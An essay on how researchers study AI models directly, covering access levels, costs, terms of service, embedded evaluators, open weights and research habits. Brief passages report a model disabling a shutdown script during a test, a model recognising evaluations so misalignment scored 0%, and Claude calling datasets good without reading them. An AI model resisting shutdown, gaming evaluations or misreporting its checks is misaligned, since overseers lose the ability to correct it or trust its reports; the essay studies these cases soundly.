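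Asking people directly would be easier. In May, METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work, but warned that respondents struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately.

People can also be wrong about how much they use AI. Almost nobody in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) said they would use it to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. On 8 of 12 easy tasks, people used AI significantly more than they had predicted, compared with 3 of 12 difficult ones. They also overestimated how much it helped with simple tasks. These errors are a problem for comparisons of users and non-users, which usually rely on self-reported use.

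Across seven studies, including a comparison of 27 countries, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it (*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*). Most of the studies measured this knowledge with a factual test. The researchers also polled four groups, and in each about two thirds or more expected people who knew more about AI to want to use it more.

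Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. If a program seems to have a sense of humour, someone who doesn't know how it works may feel awe, while someone who knows about pattern matching is less impressed. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, the relationship reversed, and people with higher scores were more willing to use AI.

Enthusiasm for AI is a poor sign that someone understands it, and a person who uses it less may know more. But better-informed people in the studies rated AI as more capable, which fits the suspicion that ignorance leads people to underestimate it. The studies are limited evidence about hands-on experience, because someone can learn how AI works from a book without trying a current model. Tully and colleagues also measured people's knowledge without changing it, so their results don't show that teaching people about AI would alter their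 opinions.

### From avoidance to false belief

There is good evidence that published studies often describe models well behind the frontier by the time people read them, and that about half of abstracts generalise beyond the models tested. The evidence that avoidance causes this lag is much weaker, since slow publication alone could account for much of it. Few studies seem to have measured whether readers believe the general claims, or how far those beliefs are from the truth.

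Among people who judge AI by their own experience, avoidance may preserve beliefs more than it creates them. Suppose someone tried a chatbot in 2023, caught it inventing a court case, and decided that it was useless for legal research. That may have been fair at the time, but if it puts her off trying newer chatbots, she won't notice if they improve. Without making any new mistake, she could go on believing something that is no longer true, unless she hears about the change from someone she trusts. This claim is more modest than Karpathy's and easier to defend, because it doesn't assume that non-users are worse judges than users. But nobody seems to have measured how many people are in her position, or how many would change their minds if they tried again.

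## What access do outside researchers have to the models?

Someone who formed an opinion of chatbots in 2023 can test that opinion on a current model in an afternoon. Finding out how often a model does something, or why, usually requires more access than a chat window provides. Unless the model's weights are public, its developer decides how much more access to allow.

### From the chat window to the weights

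*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) divides access into five categories: sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting a model's internals, modifying them, and "meta", which covers related versions of the model and information about how its developer made it. Sampling, which means sending prompts and collecting responses, starts with the API in their scheme because a chat app doesn't let a researcher automate her prompts. The table below adds the chat app and uses ChatGPT's goblin habit to show what someone could learn at each level.

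| Access | What it adds | What it could reveal about the goblins |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Conversation with the finished product | Which topics and personality settings bring them out |
| API, text only | Automated prompts and her own system prompt | How often they appear across thousands of prompts |
| Token probabilities | The model's odds for possible next words | Whether "goblin" is a likely choice even where the model writes something else |
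| Fine-tuning | Extra training on her own examples | How few playful examples it takes to spread the habit |
| Base model and training snapshots | Versions from before and during assistant training | When the habit appeared |
| Inspecting internals | Activations and gradients | Which internal patterns come before the word |
| Modifying internals | The power to suppress or replace a pattern | Whether that pattern causes the habit |

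Token probabilities save researchers the most work when a behaviour is rare. If a model begins its answer with a certain word once in 10,000 tries, a researcher who can only collect answers needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the word at least once. If the API reports the word's probability, she needs only one request. This works for a particular word or sentence, but not for something like flattery, which a model can express in many different ways. Companies have a reason to withhold the probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's architecture.

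When a researcher fine-tunes a model through an API, the company trains a copy of the model on her examples and lets her prompt the result, but keeps the weights. Evaluators use this kind of fine-tuning to bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. OpenAI publicly offered fine-tuning by reinforcement learning in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025).

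A lack of the basic information in the "meta" category can ruin a study. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it with human feedback. After publication, several credible sources told the researcher that the developer hadn't, so the explanation was worthless.

Inspecting a model's internals can show that a pattern accompanies a behaviour, but testing whether the pattern causes the behaviour requires modifying the internals. In path patching, for example, a researcher copies activations from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. If the second answer changes to resemble the first, those activations affect the answer.

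Newer schemes keep most of these distinctions and add others. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model from information about it and from the time an evaluator gets. It also lists a version of the model without safety training and the ability to turn the filters around it on or off, both of which the 2023 categories leave out. These help an evaluator find out whether a refusal comes from the model or from the filters.

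Charnock and colleagues use the term "grey-box access" for a middle level that includes token probabilities, fine-tuning and a limited view of activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the same term for access to a deployed system's records, such as its logs, system prompts and tool calls, but not to the model's weights or training data. These records may be more useful than the weights for studying products. OpenAI needed them to measure the spread of the goblins, and Anthropic needed them to work out how many requests its bugs had affected. A business or university that runs its own chatbot on a commercial model also has such records, though it would have to protect its users' privacy before letting anyone study them.

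Most outside evaluators get only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). This is enough for a lot of research. One of the 12 researchers interviewed by Bucknall and Trager said there was still plenty of "low-hanging fruit" in studying inputs and outputs. But seven of the 12, all mainly academics, said access largely determined which projects they pursued.

Bucknall and Trager also examined 66 papers on AI safety. Researchers at companies used models from inside their own organisation in 26 of 37 papers, while academics did so in one of 18. Ten of the academic papers used openly available models and five used an API. The search began with papers published by five AI organisations, so the sample overstates how common inside access is overall, but the difference between the two groups is too large for that to explain. The papers date from April 2023 or earlier, when open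 models were much further behind closed ones.

### What it costs

For text-only study through an API, money is seldom the main obstacle. In September 2026, the list price of Claude Opus 5.5 was $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 single-turn chats, each with a prompt of 5,000 tokens and an answer of 2,000:

input: 1,000 × 5,000 = 5 million tokens, at $4 per million = $20

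output: 1,000 × 2,000 = 2 million tokens, at $20 per million = $40

The total is $60. Reading the answers is a far greater burden for her. Two thousand tokens are roughly 1,500 English words, so she has 1.5 million words to read, which takes 100 hours at 250 words a minute.

Reasoning raises the bill because providers generally charge for it as output. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the same study costs $260. Long conversations are also expensive, because the prompt at each turn includes all the earlier messages and replies. If each message has 200 tokens and each reply 500, a 40-turn conversation is 28,000 tokens long, but the model receives about 554,000 tokens of input over its course. That costs about $2.60, six times as much as 40 separate questions of the same size. Providers often discount repeated text, so the real difference may be smaller.

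Agents cost much more to study. In its FrontierMath Erdős test, Epoch AI capped spending at $300 per problem. A hundred agent runs that each reached that cap would cost $30,000, 500 times as much as the thousand chats. If the agent succeeded about half the time, those runs would still leave a 95% interval of roughly ten percentage points either way. Halving that interval would take 400 runs and cost $120,000.

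Some companies give researchers credits. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program offered $1,000, and sometimes more, to people working on safety and alignment. At the prices above, $1,000 pays for more than 16,000 single-turn chats but only three agent runs at the cap. That limit on agent runs is the best argument for the proposal that funders should pay for access.

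### Terms of service and the safe harbour proposal

A researcher who can afford the tokens may still not be allowed to send the prompts she wants. A company's usage policy lists what people may not do with its models. Breaking this policy also breaks the terms of service, so the company can close her account or take legal action. To test whether a model will help write malicious software, for example, she has to ask it for some, and her requests look just like those of a criminal.

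*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that rules meant to stop misuse were also deterring research. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Losing an account can stop a researcher's other projects, so some people chose safer subjects or told only close contacts about the flaws they found. Much of this evidence comes from informal discussions among the paper's 23 contributors and their colleagues, so it shows that the problem exists but not how many researchers it affects.

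Longpre and colleagues asked companies to offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the company's rules on disclosing flaws, and a technical safe harbour, which is a promise not to suspend the researcher's account. Because anyone can claim to be a researcher, they suggested that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which accounts to authorise, or at least give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The signatories pointed out that people who test ordinary software for security flaws already had similar protections.

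Companies have since been more willing to help selected researchers than to protect all of them. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to try its upcoming models. In 2025, researchers who received free credits from Anthropic were still bound by its standard usage policies, so they could, in principle, lose their accounts for using the credits to test Claude's safeguards. Longpre and colleagues had warned that such programmes weren't a substitute for general protection. Companies decide whom to admit, and people with friends at the companies seemed to get answers when others heard nothing. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) later repeated the call for a safe harbour and added a faster appeals process for researchers.

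The missing protection is a serious problem for researchers who study misuse, but a much smaller one for those who study ciphers, metaphors or flattery, because usage policies don't normally restrict those subjects.

### Updates and retirement

Having an account doesn't guarantee that the same model will be available next month. Bucknall and Trager asked companies to tell researchers exactly which model they are using and to keep old versions running after new ones come out. Withdrawn models are a particular problem in medicine, where papers appear long after the models they test. If the developer withdraws a model before the paper is published, readers can't check the results.

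In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Anthropic can therefore run a retired model again, but outside researchers can't use the model until it does. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to a model after its successor arrives, so that they can repeat their tests. Without that access, a researcher has to collect all her data before the model is retired, and she can't use it to test questions that occur to her later.

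### Restricted releases and short tests

The newest models reach the public in stages. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and API customers due to follow within days. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, also with restricted initial access. OpenAI built the public version of Astra to refuse advanced requests about hacking, so researchers who test it on such tasks learn about its safeguards but very little about its hacking ability.

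A few organisations get to test models before release, usually with little time. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen reports that METR had three weeks for GPT-5 in 2025 and the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In that time, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they can seldom design new ones or find out whether a failure came from the model or from their own mistake.

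The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, longer than any of the three test periods above. But the developer may keep changing the model during a longer test, so the evaluators' results may be for a version that is never released.

The Code also requires "appropriate" access to the model and to information about it, but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in capability, and white-box access when a decision to release depends on the result, though this is their own reading of the Code, not official guidance. The Code's access rules are about third-party evaluations of serious risks, so they don't give a linguist any right to see the base model behind ChatGPT.

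### Evaluators inside the companies

Even a long test of the finished model would miss some problems. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no test of a final version could have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, which an outsider can't learn by prompting them.

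In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk but can demand narrow redactions. METR can object to the redactions in public without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio has a lower tier of access and needs permission to publish.

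The first result appeared three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated purpose of not helping other developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the argument on trust, and METR had negotiated the right to tell them so. Redactions had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with four companies. That report was about the risk of AI agents going rogue inside companies, so the difference may reflect the subject rather than a change in Anthropic's openness.

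OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes work with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

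These assessors can see things that no API provides, including unreleased checkpoints, source code and training data. But *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that several AI safety researchers told NPR the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

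Under its terms, Apollo can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the partners are credible and the investigations valuable, but that OpenAI still hasn't kept its promise. That seems fair, because evaluators who can speak only to approved staff about an agreed subject don't have the access an employee would.

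Deeper access makes it easier to steal a model or copy its design. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, held workshops with evaluators, security specialists and others to work out the risks of each kind of access. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. It may be harder to keep evaluators independent, because the companies choose them.

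None of this changes what most academics can do themselves. At most a few dozen people have gained access, to answer questions about the models' dangers, and the companies have agreed to those questions, while everyone else will have to wait for that group's reports.

### Open weights as a substitute

A researcher who downloads a model's weights can read its token probabilities, train it further, and inspect or change its internals, mostly without asking permission. Nobody else can update, suspend or retire her copy. She can't always get the base model or the training data, since many developers release only the finished assistant.

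The best open-weight models are also somewhat behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated the lag at about four months in May 2026. At the frontier's recent pace, that is roughly 4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than half the median gap in Gringras and Salahshoor's audit. On these figures, a researcher who used the best open-weight model available would be closer to the frontier than most of her colleagues, including many who pay for closed models.

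The comparison makes open models look a little better than they are. The four-month lag is an overall figure, and open models may take longer to gain a particular ability. The most capable open models are also too large to run on an ordinary computer, and the smaller ones that run on a laptop are more than four months behind. A researcher can rent machines or pay a hosting company to run the larger models, but a hosting company usually gives her another API, which has fewer of the advantages of having the weights. In 2023, one academic told Bucknall and Trager that fine-tuning the largest open models was too expensive and complicated to be an alternative.

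For many questions, it hardly matters that open models are a few months behind closed ones. Someone who wants to know how a model represents numbers, or whether the wording of a request changes the stories it writes, can use an open model and let other people repeat every step. Using an open model also avoids the objection that closed models are unfit for science.

Researchers can't use an open model to find out whether Claude got worse in August or what millions of people ask ChatGPT, because those questions are about particular products, with their own instructions, filters and faults. They also can't use one to find out what the most capable systems can do now. If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, researchers who study only open ones may not encounter it until the public has been exposed to it for months.

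Sometimes a researcher can find a behaviour in a closed product and then look for it in an open model, whose internals she can examine. But the two models may do the same thing for different reasons. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came from a training reward, while an open model with the same habit might have learned it from fantasy novels or from text that ChatGPT had written.

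## Which norms and programmes would encourage direct study?

Nearly anyone can send text to a current model cheaply, so lack of access can't be the main reason so few people study models closely. Most proposals for encouraging such study concern people's habits, what journals accept and who pays for researchers' time. Almost nobody has tested whether these proposals work. Some of the best advice comes from people with a different purpose, such as getting work done or studying a model's internals.

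### Habits for individuals

Wharton professor Ethan Mollick thinks people need about ten hours with these systems before they start to see what they can and can't do. Many stop sooner because AI seems weird, frightens them or gives bad answers at first, he says in a piece from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2024). He also advises people to try a model on whatever they do at work, because they won't otherwise find out where it helps. In March 2024, he said that under 5% of the people in his audiences had spent ten hours (quoted in Willison, 2024).

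Following the advice takes ten hours and perhaps a paid subscription. Mollick doesn't claim any research behind the figure, and Leanpub's *AI*, a beginner's book, quotes him calling it "as arbitrary as 10,000 steps". It is still a reasonable way to keep people from giving up after one silly answer. But his ten hours are spent working with AI, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial still misjudged AI's effect on their speed after about 30 hours each on the trial's tasks.

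Starting with one's own job helps with study in one respect, because people can spot mistakes without looking anything up when they know the subject. A tax lawyer who spends nine hours working with a model could spend a tenth hour rereading its worst answers, asking the same questions again and noting which mistakes recur.

She could then repeat those questions whenever a new model comes out. Asking ten questions five times each would cost about $3 at the prices given earlier for Claude Opus 5.5, and the answers would take about five hours to read. Repeating them is the simplest way to correct a belief that was true in 2023 but no longer is. Iacono found that researchers seldom do the equivalent. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who retest have more accurate beliefs.

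Another easy habit is to read what a model wrote before calculating any averages. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading a model's reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how this worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving a series of maths problems and was told that asking for the next one would shut it down before it had finished. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did, even when asked to allow the shutdown.

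If the researchers had only counted the runs in which the model didn't comply with the shutdown, the result would have looked like evidence of self-preservation. When they read the model's reasoning, they found it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. They added a line saying that the shutdown took absolute priority, and the model then complied every time. They didn't need the more demanding methods for examining its internals. This is only one case, chosen by the team to illustrate its own advice, and the new line may also have made the test's purpose more obvious to the model. Still, a few hours of reading gave the researchers an explanation they could test immediately.

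Simple methods are not always enough. On Anthropic's existing tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misalignment in 0% of cases, largely because it had become better at recognising the tests. To get a more realistic figure, Anthropic's researchers altered the model's activations to weaken that recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%.

*The serious people are in War Mode*, a post by someone who had been through MATS, a research-training programme, warns that Claude, when given a dataset to check, would call it good even when reading it by hand showed otherwise. The examples were meant to display a certain trait, but some only talked about it. Sometimes Claude had just searched for words associated with the trait and hadn't read the responses.

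### Small projects and mentors

Mollick advises people who want to use AI, whereas Nanda trains people to study it, though mostly by examining models' internals. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (Nanda, 2025), he tells newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics and then learn by doing research. He thinks academics in particular tend to read papers for months before trying anything. He suggests two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, with at least an hour afterwards to work out what went wrong. He also advises changing approach after two hours of learning nothing.

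Most of this also applies to studying a model by talking to it, as does Nanda's warning that feeling convinced of something is very different from its being true. He recommends keeping a running document of hypotheses, with the experiments and results for each. To get honest criticism from a model, he suggests pretending that somebody else wrote the text and that it seems wrong. This counters flattery but may bias the model towards finding fault, so it would be worth asking the opposite way as well.

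His team also lets researchers explore freely, but only for an agreed period. When it ends, they ideally talk to someone outside the project, and then they have to show that what they noticed lets them predict or do something. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising. A time limit like this would help doctoral students who can't risk spending a month reading transcripts that might lead nowhere.

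One commenter objected that such planning steers people away from the most important discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to forecast the effects of their work. The team concedes that this might be right and says its members disagree. It also acknowledges that Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic has done very well by following its curiosity and using objective tasks mainly to check its conclusions at the end. For hands-on study, two weeks seems long enough to justify or abandon most hunches, because the model answers each prompt within minutes. An abandoned question can go on the list to retry with the next model.

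Programmes such as MATS add a mentor. For one round of his MATS stream, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on a research problem and send him a write-up (*Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*). About 32 of them would get five paid weeks of mostly self-directed work online, and about eight would continue to a paid 12-week programme in person. Those in the 12-week programme worked in pairs, and each pair met him for an hour and a half a week. Mentoring all eight therefore took about 72 hours of his time, not counting selection.

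Nanda says complete newcomers in his stream often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months. This is better evidence than most of the proposals have, but it comes from the person who runs the stream, and he had already picked the applicants who did best on a research task. There is no comparison with similar people who didn't attend. He also noticed a striking improvement in his scholars within six months, and he credits much of it to better language models. There seems to be no such programme for hands-on study alone. One could admit people with much less technical training, such as literature students, who avoid AI more than most.

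### Field notes, publication and handing over questions

Larissa Schiavo, quoted by Carrigan, wants more people "willing to sit in the brush with a notebook for a while". A research group could keep its notebook as a shared file, where each entry has the date, the model's exact name, the full conversation, and a line on what the observer had expected. An entry takes a few minutes. Such notes would have helped in the dispute over GPT-4's laziness.

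Publishing an observation is harder. Nanda suggests starting with blog posts or workshop papers, which have lower standards for acceptance than conference papers. He believes that people overestimate how good a finding has to be, and that public work helps a career even without a prestigious affiliation. He would also rather see a careful negative result than a weak positive one. If someone spends an afternoon trying and failing to reproduce a rumour, a report of those attempts is useful to everyone who has heard it.

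Journals could accept short case reports, as medical journals have long done. A report would describe one behaviour, include every transcript, and make no claim about how common the behaviour is. Reviewers would have to read the transcripts, but an editor could reduce their work by trying the prompt first and returning the report if the behaviour never appears. This screening would wrongly exclude reports on rare behaviours and withdrawn models, so editors would need to allow for both.

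Schiavo also wants observers to pass their questions to experimenters, and says this has more or less happened over the past two years with models' self-reports. Early researchers treated the reports cautiously and proposed ways to check them. Later researchers added interviews about the models' welfare, experiments that intervened on the models, and studies of their internal circuits.

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan propose a cycle in which someone finds an anomaly by prompting, interpretability researchers work out which parts of the model produce it, and their explanation predicts what new prompts will do. In their example of the first two steps, researchers observed that transformers, the type of network behind language models, copy text from earlier in the prompt, and others later traced this copying to components called induction heads.

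Animal research shows that field observation and laboratory work can grow together. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* describes a boom in both the observation of wild animals and laboratory techniques during the 1970s and 1980s. Scientists have since described tool use in elephants, dolphins, crabs and birds. But laboratory researchers could still study chimpanzees when they were ready, whereas a company may withdraw a language model within a year or two. An observer of models therefore has to share her transcripts and prediction quickly, and she is more likely to do so if she expects credit when someone else confirms the prediction.

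### Rules that editors could enforce

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to enforce their reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI. Submission websites could require its three core items, which take a couple of sentences to report. Reviewers could check that the settings a researcher used are good enough to support her conclusions. They also suggest adding the items to guidelines that medical journals already use, so that authors wouldn't have another form to fill in.

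Researchers rarely report all of these details voluntarily. Among 3,052 papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could check, only 36 described every setting that applied to the model. The share rose slowly, from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. A journal that rejected incomplete papers would presumably receive more complete ones, but it is unknown whether researchers would also choose newer models or write more careful conclusions. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028, but accept that an improvement by then wouldn't prove that their checklist had caused it.

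A journal also can't make authors report what companies keep from them. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a developer transparency index whose average score recently fell from 58 to 40.

The checklist's larger limitation is that someone can fill in all 13 items without reading a single answer. It makes studies easier to interpret but does little to encourage direct study. An editor who wanted to encourage it could ask authors to submit 20 randomly chosen transcripts with a paragraph on what they noticed. This would take an author two or three hours and would occasionally reveal a broken test before publication.

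### Paying for time and for access

In 2022, Buck Shlegeris said he would probably fund people to spend at least a few months studying models through their behaviour, and that a colleague might build them simple software tools. He expected the work to suit analytically strong people who love language but not mathematics. One reader replied that they had started and were posting results on Twitter, and another was also interested in funding such work. There seems to be no public record of how many people Shlegeris paid or what they found, so we can't tell from his offer whether such grants work.

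Gringras and Salahshoor want funders to pay for API access and to require researchers to disclose how they set up the model. They fear that otherwise only a few rich laboratories with close ties to industry will be able to test the best models properly, while independent academics are left with older, free models. They say the main British and American public funders have an interest in preventing this. They haven't estimated how much difference the money would make.

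Money for access might not make much difference to studies of conversation. In the earlier example, a thousand single-turn chats cost about $60, and the answers took 100 hours to read. At $30 an hour for a research assistant, the reading costs $3,000, or 50 times as much as the tokens. A funder who wants more of this work should mostly pay for people's time, as Shlegeris offered to do. Money for access matters far more to someone who studies agents. Disclosure is worth requiring in both cases, since it costs the funder almost nothing.

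### Researchers' welfare, courtesy to models and colleagues who refuse

Long hours with models affect some people badly. Mollick says it takes "three sleepless nights" to grasp what AI can do, and in the Pioneers of AI episode *Your ‘AI crisis’ is totally normal but you’ll be fine* he assures listeners that everyone gets through it, which he can't know. In May 2026, the biologist Richard Dawkins announced that he had talked for three days to an instance of Claude, which he named Claudia, and had been moved to tell it that it was conscious. According to the podcast Conspicuous Cognition, many people mocked him.

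Dawkins may well have been wrong, but nobody can check conversations that people are too embarrassed to share. Colleagues would do better to ask for the transcript and put the same questions to the model with the opposite slant. A reader of Anna Salamon's post feared warped judgement. A group could guard against this by having someone who wasn't in the conversations read a few each week, and by treating lost sleep as a reason to stop. The reading takes about an hour of a colleague's time. These precautions probably wouldn't help someone who is becoming seriously ill, who needs a doctor.

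The model itself might also be capable of being harmed. Robert Long, who researches AI welfare, points out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that people are bad at understanding and caring about minds unlike their own, especially when there is money in not caring. He gives factory farming as an example of something people wouldn't have chosen in advance and now find hard to reverse. He suspects that current models probably have no conscious experience, but he is very uncertain. Salamon's argument for kindness is more practical. The outline of her post in LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), an audio edition, includes the claims that contexts that encourage friendship are probably better for AI alignment and that friendship isn't enough.

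Politeness takes no effort, but it is part of the prompt and can change the answers, so an investigator should record it and vary it like any other part of the prompt. Sometimes she needs to be unpleasant, for example to find out how a model responds to abuse. A sensible rule would be to decide beforehand how many such conversations she needs and not to run more for amusement, since she loses very little by following it even if models feel nothing.

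Norms that encourage people to use models can put pressure on those who object. Mollick's advice to bring AI into everything is harmless as a suggestion to volunteers, but a head of department who imposed it would override staff objections to energy use, labour conditions and copying. A group can still use the skills of someone who refuses. She may be willing to code existing transcripts or examine contracts and training data, and if she declines that too, the group loses one reader.

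### Should everyone get some experience, or should a few people specialise?

One argument for having people from many fields use models directly is that they notice different things. Ten people from ten fields will ask a model things that no testing specialist would think of, and will recognise mistakes that she would miss. They will also be better able to judge her reports, because they have some idea of what models are like. If they all depend on her opinion, they will all share her mistakes.

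But if ten people each spend ten hours studying a model, the group can end up with ten beginners. Estimating how common a behaviour is takes hundreds of answers, fixed questions and some statistics, and few people will learn to do that properly alongside their main work. A specialist can also remember how earlier models behaved. Her colleagues have reason to trust her if she publishes her transcripts and makes predictions that turn out to be right. Long immersion may still have distorted her sense of what is interesting.

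Suppose a department has ten members, each from a different field, and a total of 100 hours to read a model's answers. In one of those fields, though nobody knows which, the model makes a particular mistake in 5% of its answers. At first, only the member from that field would recognise the mistake. Each member can read ten answers an hour.

If everyone spends ten hours on their own field, the specialist in the field with the mistake reads 100 answers and has a 99% chance of seeing it. If one specialist instead spends all 100 hours on her own field, the department has only a one-in-ten chance of finding the mistake, because it has to be in that field. But after everyone has spent ten hours, the department has no time left to measure anything. The person who found the mistake may have seen it five times in 100 answers, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 11% for how often it occurs,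 and she chose the questions herself, so they may not be representative.

The members could split the time differently. Each first spends four hours on their own field and keeps dated notes, which takes 40 hours in total. The relevant member reads only 40 answers and has an 87% chance of seeing the mistake. If she does, she writes a definition that an outsider can apply, and a colleague with more practice at testing spends 50 hours reading 500 answers to new questions. She and one other member use the last ten hours to mark the same 50 answers independently and check whether they agree. If 25 of the 500 answers contain the mistake, the interval is about 3% to 7%, assuming the answers are independent.

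This plan lowers the chance of finding the mistake by 12 percentage points but gives a usable estimate of how common it is. That seems worthwhile for most groups, but less so as the mistake gets rarer. If it affects 1% of answers in one field, the chance of finding it is only a third in four hours and about 63% in ten. If the mistake appeared in every field and anyone could recognise it, the specialist could have found it alone.

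The right split also depends on what the group has to decide. Ten lecturers who each set their own exams need to know how a model handles their questions, so they should stay close to ten hours each. Ten researchers who plan to publish one claim about a model should give most of the time to whoever will test that claim. Both groups will need to repeat some of the work when the next model comes out, and they would learn where to start by spending an hour each on the saved questions.
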